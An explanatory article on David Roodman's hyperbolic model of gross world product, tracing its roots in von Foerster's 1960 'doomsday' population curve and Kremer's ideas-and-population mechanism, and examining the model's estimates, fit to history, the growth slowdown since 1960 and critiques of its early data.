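# Roodman's hyperbolic model of gross world product and the extrapolation to explosive growth

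## Hyperbolic growth and why it predicts infinity

Roodman's hyperbolic model is a statistical model of world economic output over the last 12,000 years. David Roodman built it in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, to find out whether past growth helps predict future growth. He measures output by gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. In the model, the percentage growth rate of GWP tends to rise as GWP rises. A smooth curve with that property reaches infinity at a finite date, and the median date in Roodman's fitted model is 2047.

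Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) is a report for general readers. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), contains the statistics behind it. The paper is dated June 2020, but he did not post it to a preprint archive until May 2026.

One reason to look so far back is that growth has changed so much. In 1990 dollars, Roodman puts GWP at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 a year each) and at $73.6 trillion in 2019. The latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, while the earliest ones probably took millennia.

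Someone reasoning from present conditions would still expect growth to slow. The United Nations expects population growth to fade, poor countries' growth slows as they catch up with rich ones, and US income per head has grown steadily at about 1.7% a year since 1820. Together, these suggest world growth of 2.5% a year or less in this century. Roodman calls this the inside view. An outside view is a forecast based on the statistics of past cases rather than the details of the present one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that adding an outside view makes forecasts more accurate. Roodman wanted to see how sharply the two views would conflict, and he does not argue that the outside view should be preferred.

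### The equation

Exponential growth has a fixed percentage rate. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, whether it is the size of Belgium or of the world. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises as a positive power of the level:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

Here Y is output, s is a constant that sets the pace, and B is the scale effect. If B is zero, the equation reduces to exponential growth. Any positive B makes it hyperbolic. (Some authors keep the word "hyperbolic" for the case where B is exactly 1. Roodman's own word for the general case is "superexponential".)

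With Roodman's preferred estimate of B = 0.55, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold, because 3.5 to the power 0.55 is about 2. An economy that starts at 3% growth takes about 30 years to complete its first 3.5-fold rise, and is then growing at 6%. The next rise takes 15 years, the one after that between seven and eight, and so on, each taking half as long as the one before. There are infinitely many of these rises, but together they take only 61 years, so output in the model becomes infinite at the end of that time.

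The algebra is short. Define x as Y^(−B), a quantity that shrinks as output grows. When Y follows the hyperbolic equation, x falls by the same amount, sB, every year. It is a straight line heading down, and a straight line heading down hits zero. Turning x back into output gives the solution, with Y₀ as output today and t as years from now:

Y = (Y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

Output is infinite when the bracket reaches zero, which happens at t = Y₀^(−B) / (sB). Today's growth rate, g, is s × Y₀^B, so the expression simplifies:

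years left = 1 / (B × g)

The time left until the model predicts infinite output depends only on the scale effect, B, and the current growth rate, not on the size of the economy. With B at 0.55, that time is about 26 years at 7% growth, 61 at 3% and 91 at 2%. If growth stays at 3% for a decade instead of accelerating, infinity is still about 61 years away when the decade ends. This calculation assumes a smooth curve and omits shocks, such as wars and epidemics, and depreciation, the steady loss of what people have built or learned. Roodman's full model includes both.

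A positive B also implies that people affect one another and that the effect is, on balance, helpful. If an exponentially growing population were split into two halves that never interacted, each half would keep the same percentage growth rate, so the total would grow as before. But if the population were growing hyperbolically with B = 1, the split would halve each half's percentage growth rate.

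### The forecast for Friday 13 November 2026

The first people to fit this equation to history applied it to population. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois published a short paper in *Science*. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) began with the usual models of animal populations, in which crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply for a while and then level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that humans might differ because they can communicate and so form coalitions, and a bigger coalition may do better against nature than a small one.

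They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, threw out any they suspected of being copies of others, and fitted the curve by least squares. It came out as

population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

with the years left running out at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The 0.99 is 1/B, so B was about 1.01, and the growth rate of population was almost exactly proportional to population. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was 7%.

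The exact day, 13 November, was von Foerster's birthday and was chosen as a joke, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) recounts how newspapers and magazines around the world picked up the story.

Von Foerster did not expect an infinite number of people either. Time's 1960 report *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* presents the equation as an attention-getting argument for birth control, and the paper ends with a call for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to keep the population constant. Keeping it constant would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the whole paper as tongue-in-cheek and takes its real subject to be a mechanism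 of this kind.

The curve fit well for three decades. It gives 5.0 billion people for the start of 1990, slightly below the real figure of about 5.3 billion. Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections began to falter around 1993. After that the gap grew quickly. The formula gives 63 billion people for the start of 2024, while the United Nations (2024) put that year's population at 8.2 billion.

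When the date passed, the world's population was about 8.3 billion and growing at 0.83% a year, according to the UN projections in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The growth rate had peaked at just over 2% in 1963, three years after the paper came out, according to the UN data in Ortiz-Ospina's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026). The UN now expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

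The forecast's error band runs to 2032, so its deadline has not passed, but population growth is already too slow for the forecast to be right. Six years before an explosion, the curve requires growth of about 17% a year, and the actual rate is 0.83%. At that rate, with B at 1.01, the formula for the years left puts infinity 119 years away, and that gap is widening. Births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, which is close to the cut that von Foerster and colleagues had asked for. Cohen's explanation is that people chose to have fewer children.

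The failure bears on Roodman's project because the 1960 fit was so good. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They had to extend the curve only 4% in time beyond their last data point, but a hyperbolic curve adds more people in that last stretch than in all the time before it. The two thousand years of data that fit the curve so closely included none of that growth.

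### Kremer's mechanism

Von Foerster and colleagues explained their curve only with a remark about coalitions. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), by the economist Michael Kremer, derives the curve from three assumptions.

The first is about ideas. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, so twice as many people come up with twice as many inventions. An invention is also "nonrival": one farmer's use of a better plough design takes nothing away from the next farmer, and the cost of inventing it is the same for a thousand users as for a billion. If A stands for the level of technology and p for population, then

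growth rate of A = g × p

where g is now research productivity per person.

The second assumption is that people work a fixed amount of land and produce output of A × p^α, where A is technology, p is population and α is less than 1. Output rises in proportion to technology, but each extra person adds less than the last because everyone shares the same land. At a given level of technology, income per head therefore falls as population grows.

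The third comes from Thomas Malthus. When income is above subsistence, population rises; when it is below, population falls. In the simple version of the model this adjustment is instant, and population always sits at the number that current technology can feed. With α at two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people and leaves everyone as poor as before. In general,

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

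Now substitute the first equation into this one:

growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

The growth rate of population is proportional to population. This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1, the value that von Foerster and colleagues had found by curve-fitting.

Proportionality depends on ideas staying equally easy to find. Kremer relaxed this assumption with a more general research equation from the economist Charles Jones, in which past inventions can help or hinder new ones. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the same effort produces less and less percentage growth. B then drops from 1 to about two thirds, but growth is still hyperbolic. Ideas can get much harder to find without stopping the acceleration, as long as each improvement also increases the number of people looking for the next one.

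Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back a million years. The table shows some of his figures, and the last column is the growth rate divided by the population.

| Year | Population | Annual growth over the following period | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 million | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 1 CE | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.3% |
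| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 1750 | 720 million | 0.45% | 0.6% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 0.4% |

If B were exactly 1 and nothing disturbed the process, the last column would be constant. It varies by a factor of about seven, which is small compared with the almost 7,000-fold rise in the growth rate between the first row and 1960. The oldest figures are guesses, and Kremer's full table also includes setbacks such as the Black Death, which shrank the world's population in the 1300s.

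He then estimated the power directly. Giving more weight to longer periods, he got B = 1.03 (standard error 0.08) from the whole series and 1.22 (0.11) when he stopped at 1960, before birth rates had turned down. Roodman cites the second figure in reviewing this work. Without the weights, the same two samples gave 1.43 and 0.91. Leaving out the last two observations therefore raises B under one method and lowers it under the other, and Kremer advised taking the estimates "with a grain of salt". The differences affect the predicted date. At 2% growth, a B of 1.22 puts infinity 41 years away and a B of 0.91 puts it 55 years away. They matter much less for the basic shape of the growth curve, because all four estimates are many standard errors above zero.

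A long series in which everything rises together is weak evidence about causes. Kremer found a better test in geography. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. If more people mean more ideas, the larger landmasses should have advanced further, and by 1500 they had. Kremer gives population densities of 4.85 people per square kilometre for the Old World, 0.36 for the Americas and 0.026 for Australia. Tasmania's density was about the same as Australia's, but the Tasmanians lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and the means of making fire. The population of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the probability of five regions falling into the predicted technological order by chance at 1 in 120.

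The result is striking, but it rests on five data points, and the model matches the ranking better than the population densities. When Kremer fitted his equation to the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, less than a sixth of his own estimate.

Kremer's equation has the same flaw as the 1960 curve. He acknowledged in a footnote that it would produce infinite population in finite time were it not for the demographic transition, the shift after which richer societies have fewer children. Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence, so GWP growth was mostly population growth, and a study like this could use either series. After that, the transition broke the link between population and the size of the economy. Roodman chose GWP, which he thought was the better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. GWP growth had also slowed less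 than population growth.

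## Roodman's random-growth model and its estimates

Kremer's model has a single feedback loop, in which more people produce more ideas, and more ideas support more people. Real economies also use part of their output to create machines, buildings and schools. Roodman therefore started from the standard theory of economic growth, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, and worked out how it has to change to produce accelerating growth.

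### Why steady growth has to be assumed

A typical version of Solow's model combines four inputs: labour, capital (machines and buildings), human capital (skills) and technology. People consume most of the output and invest the rest in capital and human capital, which gradually wear out. These two inputs are endogenous, meaning they grow because output is reinvested in them. Labour and technology are exogenous, which means they grow at a rate fixed outside the model, such as 1% a year.

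With this set-up, growth settles to a constant rate. Each extra machine adds less than the last when the number of workers stays the same, so investment alone cannot sustain growth. In the long run, output per person grows at the same rate as technology, which the modeller chooses in advance. Roodman says that Solow in effect built the outcome he wanted into his model. Solow did so because income per head in industrial countries had grown fairly steadily for a century, and because he preferred to leave the source of new technology to later research. He was also wary of models in which a quantity becomes infinite by a finite date, rather than just growing without limit over time.

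The assumption is still widely used. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, looked at papers that project GWP to 2100. Most assumed that technology advances at a constant rate, and all took labour from outside the model, often from UN projections.

Over thousands of years the assumption is harder to defend, because it implies that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast it invents things. Roodman dropped it and gave labour and technology the same kind of equation as capital, so that output feeds every input. The resulting system is unstable, and its inputs generally either explode to infinity in finite time or decay. In one simulation he started population at 1 and the other three inputs at 0.03117. The economy stayed nearly static for a long time and then exploded around the year 1800. When he started those three inputs at 0.03107, the economy never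 escaped decay.

Steady growth is possible in such a system only if its parameters satisfy an exact equality. Economists call this a knife-edge condition, and Davidson cites a 2007 proof by Jakub Growiec that a wide class of growth models needs one for steady growth. He also discusses a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto that may avoid the condition, in which new firms keep spreading research money more thinly, at just the rate that holds growth constant. Davidson gives this model only a little weight, partly because it requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, while many real markets have become more concentrated.

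### From 1 to 4 to 36

Roodman uses a small example to show where the acceleration comes from. An economy starts with 1 unit each of labour, capital, human capital and technology, and produces 1 unit of output a year. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to add 1 unit to every input, so each input doubles to 2.

Doubling labour, capital and human capital is like building a second copy of the economy, so it doubles output. Doubling technology as well doubles output again, to four times its original level, because both copies can use the same ideas.

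In the next generation there is four times as much output to reinvest, so each input gains 4 units and goes from 2 to 6. Output rises to 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase, compared with fourfold in the first generation. In the third generation each input gains 36 units, making 42, and output rises 49-fold to 1,764.

If technology had stayed at 1 throughout, output would have gone 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth. Growth accelerates because the economy reinvests in technology as well as in its other inputs. This gives it increasing returns, meaning that doubling all its inputs more than doubles its output.

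### Growth when ideas get harder to find

In the example, a unit of research spending always buys the same amount of new technology. Real research may get more expensive as the easy discoveries run out. Roodman's equation for technology allows for this:

new technology per year = s × A^φ × Y

Here A is the level of technology, Y is output, s sets the share of output that goes into research, and φ (phi) is the technology-returns parameter. The full equation also subtracts a little for lost knowledge. If φ is zero, a given amount of research spending adds the same amount to technology at any level. If φ is negative, it adds less as the level of technology rises.

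In Roodman's worked case, an explosion is possible as long as φ is above −9. This threshold comes from comparing the growth of output with the growth of research costs. Capital, labour and human capital each have an exponent of 0.3 in his production equation, and natural resources, which are in fixed supply, have the remaining 0.1. If technology doubles, the extra output funds more machines, people and schooling, which produce more output in turn. Only the fixed resources limit this process, and their exponent is so small that output eventually rises by a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000. The research spending needed to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate rises by a factor of 2^(1−φ). Output rises by more than this if 1 − φ is less than 10, meaning φ is above −9.

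Recent data are far from that limit. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured how much research the United States has needed to keep productivity growing. Roodman adapted their method to his equation and got a φ of about −3 for 1930–2015. At that value, each doubling of technology means further progress takes 16 times the resources, and a thousandfold rise in output provides far more than enough.

The thousandfold rise depends on population growing along with everything else. If population is held fixed, the threshold in Roodman's formulas moves from −9 to about −1.6. Doubling technology then raises output only about sixfold, too little to cover a sixteenfold rise in research costs, so growth no longer explodes. Davidson also finds, more generally, that with realistic values the increasing returns are too weak for explosive growth once higher output stops producing more people. So Kremer's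 result, that growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, does not automatically apply to an economy with a stable or shrinking population. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (the innovation-network model) also weighs feedback loops against diminishing returns to ideas.

### Reducing many inputs to one

Roodman could not fit the four-input system to history because it has too many parameters for the data and, in general, no exact solution. He replaced it with a single equation for GWP, which he justifies mathematically by how such a system behaves as it approaches an explosion. All the exploding inputs reach infinity at the same moment, because each depends on the same output. Depreciation stops mattering, since losing 3% of the machines each year is trivial when their number is growing by 50%. The strongest feedback dominates the others, and each input's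 growth rate comes close to a power of its own level. This relationship is the hyperbolic equation, and Roodman interprets the fitted scale effect, B, as a measure of that strongest feedback.

This justification is strongest near an explosion, but most of the historical data come from long before one. Roodman acknowledges that a single variable cannot represent the Malthusian balance between population and income.

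### Building the GWP series

GWP is population times income per head. For population from 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE, Roodman used the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. From 1500 he used the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures, and for the last few years he used the UN's.

Maddison also supplied income per head for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onwards, with some later revisions for western Europe. The $400 for 10,000 BCE is Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Roodman filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This produces some odd results, such as a slight fall in income between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death left surviving Europeans better off.

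The table gives some of his figures in 1990 dollars. The last column is the average growth rate of GWP since the row above.

| Year | Population | Income per head | GWP | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 million | $400 | $1.6 billion | |
| 1000 BCE | 50 million | $444 | $22 billion | 0.03% |
| 1 CE | 168 million | $467 | $78 billion | 0.13% |
| 1000 | 265 million | $453 | $120 billion | 0.04% |
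| 1500 | 438 million | $625 | $274 billion | 0.17% |
| 1820 | 1.04 billion | $712 | $741 billion | 0.31% |
| 1913 | 1.79 billion | $1,543 | $2.8 trillion | 1.4% |
| 1950 | 2.53 billion | $2,104 | $5.3 trillion | 1.8% |
| 2019 | 7.62 billion | $9,663 | $73.6 trillion | 3.9% |

His preferred sample has 36 of these data points, 24 of them before 1800. Because the early ones are so uncertain, he gave the oldest about a third of the weight of the newest.

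### Adding randomness

Kremer estimated his equation by regression. He used the population at each date to predict the average growth rate until the next, and treated the rest as random error. Roodman objects that this is inconsistent when growth depends on size. If an economy has a lucky five years, it begins the next five larger and so tends to grow faster. Errors over ten years are therefore distributed differently from errors over five, with more very high outcomes, but Kremer's regression assumes the same shape of error for both. This is a serious problem for data whose gaps range from nine years to 5,000.

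Roodman's solution was a diffusion, a continuous-time equation with a random shock at every instant. Shocks compound with growth over any gap, long or short, and the equation yields a probability distribution over paths instead of one path. In some simulated histories the economy takes off thousands of years before it does in others. The equation is

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B))dW

where dY is the change in GWP over a tiny interval of time, dt. It has three parts:

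- **Reinvestment, sY^(1+B).** Dividing by Y gives a growth rate of s × Y^B, which is the hyperbolic equation with scale effect B.
- **Depreciation, δY.** When δ (delta) is negative, GWP loses a fixed percentage each year. When it is positive, GWP gains one.
- **Shocks, σ√(Y·Y^(1+B))dW.** The term dW is a random step, equally likely to be up or down, and σ (sigma) sets the typical size. The square root makes the shocks larger as GWP rises.

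Roodman chose the square-root term because it makes the equation solvable, but he warns that it may misstate how random history has been. With his fitted values, the shocks have a standard deviation of about 0.5% of GWP a year in 10,000 BCE and about 10% in 2019. The 2019 figure is far too high. In his annual data since 1950, the largest fall in GWP was 0.7%, in 2009.

The solution uses the same substitution as the smooth version, X = Y^(−B). With shocks and depreciation, X no longer falls in a straight line, and its equation becomes

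dX = (bX + c)dt + √(2aX)dW

where a, b and c are combinations of s, B, δ and σ. William Feller solved this equation in 1951, and finance specialists know it as the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross model of interest rates. An interest rate in that model drifts back towards an average, and its shocks shrink as it nears zero. In Roodman's fit, X drifts towards zero instead, and GWP explodes when it arrives.

Because the equation has a known solution, Roodman could calculate the probability of each GWP figure given the one before it. He then searched for the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the recorded sequence most likely. To test the method, he simulated histories with B set to 0.552 and estimated B from them. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for a regression like Kremer's. As he points out, the comparison favours his method because his own equation generated the histories.

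### The main estimates

Roodman's preferred fit estimates B at 0.55 (standard error 0.05), and a statistical test decisively rejects exponential growth. With GWP starting at its 2019 level, the fitted model gives a median explosion year of 2047 (standard error 8 years) and a probability of about 10^−69 that GWP never explodes.

The date is early because the fitted equation gives too high a growth rate for the current economy. At the 2019 level of GWP, s × Y^B is about 7% a year, but actual growth that year was 2.9%. Starting from 3% instead, the smooth curve takes 61 years to reach infinity, which puts the date around 2080.

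The probability of 10^−69 is so small because, in the model, the economy can avoid explosive growth only if shocks shrink it until depreciation outweighs reinvestment. The fitted threshold for that is a GWP of about $69 million, enough to keep some 170,000 people at subsistence. This threshold is very uncertain, since the estimate of δ is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

All these figures depend on the equation being right. The standard error of 8 years reflects only the imprecision of the four fitted parameters, not the possibility that growth follows some other law. A probability like 10^−69 is not useful to anyone who thinks that possibility has even a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

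Roodman also ran the calculation from 10,000 BCE, as if the rest of history were unknown. The median explosion year is then 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years, and the chance of no explosion is 1.6 × 10^−10.

Davidson used Roodman's model to predict the first year of explosive growth, which he defines as GWP growth above 30% a year. The median prediction was 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

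The fit also gives a rough estimate of 0.20 for φ, the technology-returns parameter, with a standard error of 0.18. This suggests that research spending had roughly constant returns over the long run. The estimate is well above the −3 for the recent United States. Roodman concludes that ideas may have become harder to find in recent decades, with no clear trend over the longer span of history. But his conversion from B to φ assumes that every input, including population, responds to output.

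### How much the estimates move

Roodman fitted the equation to four versions of the GWP series, two starting in 1 million BCE and two in 10,000 BCE. For the period after 1950, he used either every year or one year per decade plus 2019. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Start of data | Data after 1950 | B | Median explosion year | Chance of no explosion, from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) | 98% |
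| 1 million BCE | Every decade | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) | 61% |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) | 15% |
| 10,000 BCE | Every decade | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) | 1.6 × 10^−10 |

The median ranges from 2041 to 2073. Roodman "mildly" prefers the last row. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids the period before language, when ideas spread differently. Using one year per decade keeps booms and recessions from distorting the estimate of long-term growth. Both reasons are sensible, but the second choice alone makes the median 26 years earlier.

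The probabilities in the last column vary far more than the dates in the table, from near-certainty that humanity would never take off to near-certainty that it would.

Errors in the ancient data have little effect on the model's median explosion year. Roodman cut the oldest GWP figures by almost two thirds, with smaller cuts for later ones, and the median moved from 2047 to 2050. When he instead multiplied the oldest figures by 2.7, with smaller increases for later ones, it moved to 2043.

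Roodman also tried a GWP series by the economist Brad De Long, who estimated early incomes differently and added extra growth after 1800 to allow for better and more varied goods. De Long's series stops in 2000, so Roodman cut his own off there as well to make the two comparable. His own data then gave a B of 0.60 and a median explosion year of 2031, while De Long's gave 0.52 and 2022, which has already passed. Adding the data for 2000–2019 to Roodman's series changed the median by more, from 2031 to 2047. The predicted explosion was therefore 31 years away using data to 2000, and still 28 years away using data to 2019.

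The method works better for some series than for others. Applied to population, it gives almost the same B as for gross world product, 0.56, but a median explosion year of 2175. Applied to income per head, it gives a B of 1.7, and the median simulated history, starting in 10,000 BCE, explodes around 6800 BCE. Roodman had expected a worse fit for income per head because his equation describes something that people reinvest in its own growth, and income per head is a ratio of two such things.

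## How well the model fits history and the slowdown since 1960

Roodman used his fitted equation to simulate 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE, and the real GWP series stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. This is a lenient test, because he had fitted the equation to the same data and the simulated histories spread very widely. In one batch of twenty, one economy explodes by 3000 BCE and others have still not exploded by 5000 CE. Roodman also tried the harder test of predicting figures that the fit had not used.

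### Predicting each figure from earlier ones

For 1820, Roodman fitted the equation only to data up to 1700, simulated thousands of paths from 1700 to 1820, and compared the results with actual GWP. The actual figure, $741 billion, was higher than about 95% of the simulated results. He did the same for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, using only earlier data each time.

The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits now included the fast growth before them. But the figures since 1960 are low, and Roodman singles out the four from 1990 onwards.

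If the equation were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and none would depend on the one before. A single figure above the 90th percentile would be unremarkable, but three in a row, at any given place in the series, would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. Each forecast starts from actual GWP at the previous date, so it already includes the effect of any earlier lucky spell, which should not make another more likely. The runs therefore suggest that something other than the size of the economy raised growth for a century and later held it down for decades.

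Roodman's formal tests of his preferred fit support the same conclusion. The percentiles pass a test for even scatter (p = 0.49) but fail a test for independence (p = 0.007). He warns that they may have passed the first test only because the sample is small. The fit that uses every year since 1950 fails both tests.

When Roodman plotted GWP on stretched axes, the points lay close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions looked like ripples on it. He wanted to know whether they were just noise around one long trend. Under his model, the industrial revolution was not just noise.

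### The shortfall in recent decades

The table compares actual growth in each period with the rate that Roodman's preferred equation gives for GWP at the start of that period. The rates are calculated from his published estimates.

| Period | Growth rate from the equation | Actual average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
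| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

This equation was fitted to the whole series, including the slow recent decades, so its rates for the 1950s and 1960s are too low. Even so, the rates in the two columns cross around 1980 and then diverge. Output grew almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019. With a scale effect of 0.55, this increase should have more than tripled the growth rate, but the rate fell from about 5% to between 3% and 4%.

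Davidson attributes the problem to the model basing its growth rate only on the level of GWP, without separately accounting for how fast the economy has been growing. As a result, its median growth rate for 2020 was 7%, while economies at the technological frontier had recently been growing at about 2%.

The difference matters because the early doublings of the growth rate take longest. Going from 2% to 7% takes 1.8 doublings, and another 1.8 lead to 24%. A model that starts at 7% has therefore skipped half the doublings between 2% and 24%, and they are the slow half. On a smooth curve,

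years until 30% growth = (1/B) × (1/g − 1/0.30)

where g is today's growth rate. With B at 0.55, the wait is about 20 years from a start at 7%, 46 years from 3.5% and 85 years from 2%.

Davidson's simulations, which include the random shocks, give similar results. When he set 2020 growth to 3.5%, roughly the world average for the previous 20 years, the median date for 30% growth moved from 2043 to about 2075. Scaling growth down to 2% moved it to 2110, and another way of making that adjustment gave 2120 to 2140. He gives the adjusted versions more weight than the original, even as an outside view, but does not claim that they are better models, since they will overcorrect if recent growth has been unusually slow.

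The years since 2019 provide a small test on data Roodman did not have. On a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047, that date was 28 years away in 2019 and is 21 years away in 2026. With B at 0.552, output in 2026 should be (28/21)^(1/0.552), or about 1.7 times its 2019 level. This figure is calculated from his estimates and is not a forecast he published.

Actual output is about 1.23 times its 2019 level. That figure compounds the annual growth rates in the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *Statistical Appendix* (2026), which are −2.7% for 2020, 6.7% for 2021 and between 3.1% and 3.8% for each year since. The 2026 rate, 3.1%, is a forecast from April, and the IMF was still forecasting 3.1% in October, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The pandemic explains little of the gap. If the economy had grown by 3.3% in both 2020 and 2021,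 output would now be about 1.26 times its 2019 level.

Seven years of slow growth cannot refute the model by themselves, because its random shocks are large. By a rough calculation from Roodman's estimates, the 23% increase over those years falls at about the 15th percentile of the model's range for 2026. But the slow growth extends a run of low values that was already hard to explain as chance. The IMF projects no acceleration, with growth of 3.1% in 2031.

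Official statistics might be missing some growth because they handle new products badly. For example, it is hard to say what a smartphone would have cost in 2000. Davidson doubts that correcting for this would reconcile the model with the slowdown since 1960. Statisticians face the same problem with the 1700s and 1800s, so a correction could raise estimates of early growth as well as recent growth. He also thinks that people's willingness to pay for free services such as email and social media is too small to make a large difference.

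### When output stopped producing people

The leading explanation for the slowdown is the demographic transition. Roodman's model with several inputs assumes that higher output leads to more people. According to Davidson, fertility has fallen since about 1880 while output per person has risen, so higher output no longer leads to more people and, through them, more ideas. Davidson argues that the transition, together with a theory in which people produce technology, explains both the acceleration of growth over 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per head in frontier economies over the last 150 years.

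A small extension of Kremer's research equation shows how this can work:

growth rate of A = g × p × A^(−β)

As before, A is technology, p is population and g is research productivity. The new parameter, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 2, each doubling of technology quadruples the number of people needed for the next 1% improvement.

In Kremer's Malthusian economy, with α at two thirds, population is proportional to A³. Substituting this into the equation for technology growth gives a growth rate proportional to A³ × A^(−2), or A, so growth accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find.

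After the transition, population grows at a rate that no longer depends on output. If it grows at 2% a year, technology growth settles at 1% a year. Faster technology growth would slow back down, because the difficulty of finding ideas would rise faster than the number of people looking for them, and slower growth would speed up for the opposite reason. The same research equation therefore gives accelerating growth before the transition and steady growth after it.

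In this semi-endogenous growth model, research drives technology, but steady growth needs a steadily growing number of researchers. Charles Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001) fits a richer version, which also determines birth rates, to data going back to 25,000 BCE. Oded Galor and David Weil's "unified growth theory" adds education and land. Roodman accepts that models like theirs can better explain both the industrial revolution and the slow, steady growth of recent decades.

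The idea also fits the fact that income per head in frontier economies is growing no faster than in 1870, even though world population has risen about sixfold since then. In Kremer's simplest version, in which ideas stay equally easy to find, six times as many people should make technology grow six times as fast. A semi-endogenous model implies no such speed-up. Davidson prefers semi-endogenous models for forecasting, unless higher output again leads to more people. These models imply that growth will gradually slow if world population levels off, as most forecasters expect.

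Roodman is not fully convinced. If population growth drives growth in income per head, the two should slow together. But in the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per head kept growing at about the same rate. This is a problem for the simplest version of the theory. However, the theory depends on the number of researchers, which can grow faster than the population while a rising share of workers goes into research. Better education has a similar effect. Neither trend can continue forever, so steady American growth in income per head may not last.

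Roodman also suggests that the slowdown could be a "century-scale pause". There have been earlier pauses. In his series, for example, growth fell by about two thirds in the millennium after 1 CE and later recovered. That slowdown lasted much longer than the 60 years since 1960, but in the model growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, not simply as time passes. GWP rose by only about half between 1 and 1000 CE and has risen more than tenfold since 1960, so the recent slowdown is a much larger departure from the model than the ancient one.

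### Whether the early data show a trend at all

The ancient slowdown also depends on how many people were alive in 1 CE, which nobody knows precisely. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had commented on drafts of Roodman's paper, made this uncertainty central to a wider criticism in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He examined the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century, and found very little support for it. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he argued that a single transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

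Much of his case concerns the sources of the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman notes that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, partly because authors have copied and adjusted each other's figures. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplies most of Roodman's early data, acknowledged that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

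A 50% error in the population estimate for 1 CE is enough to remove the early acceleration. In Roodman's series, population grows by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.064% from then until 1500. If 252 million people were alive in 1 CE instead of 168 million, the two rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, and growth slows down slightly. An error of that size is well within the ±75% range that Roodman uses for that date. His sensitivity check does not settle whether growth was accelerating before 1500, because he moved all the early figures in the same direction. He found only that such errors hardly change the predicted explosion date.

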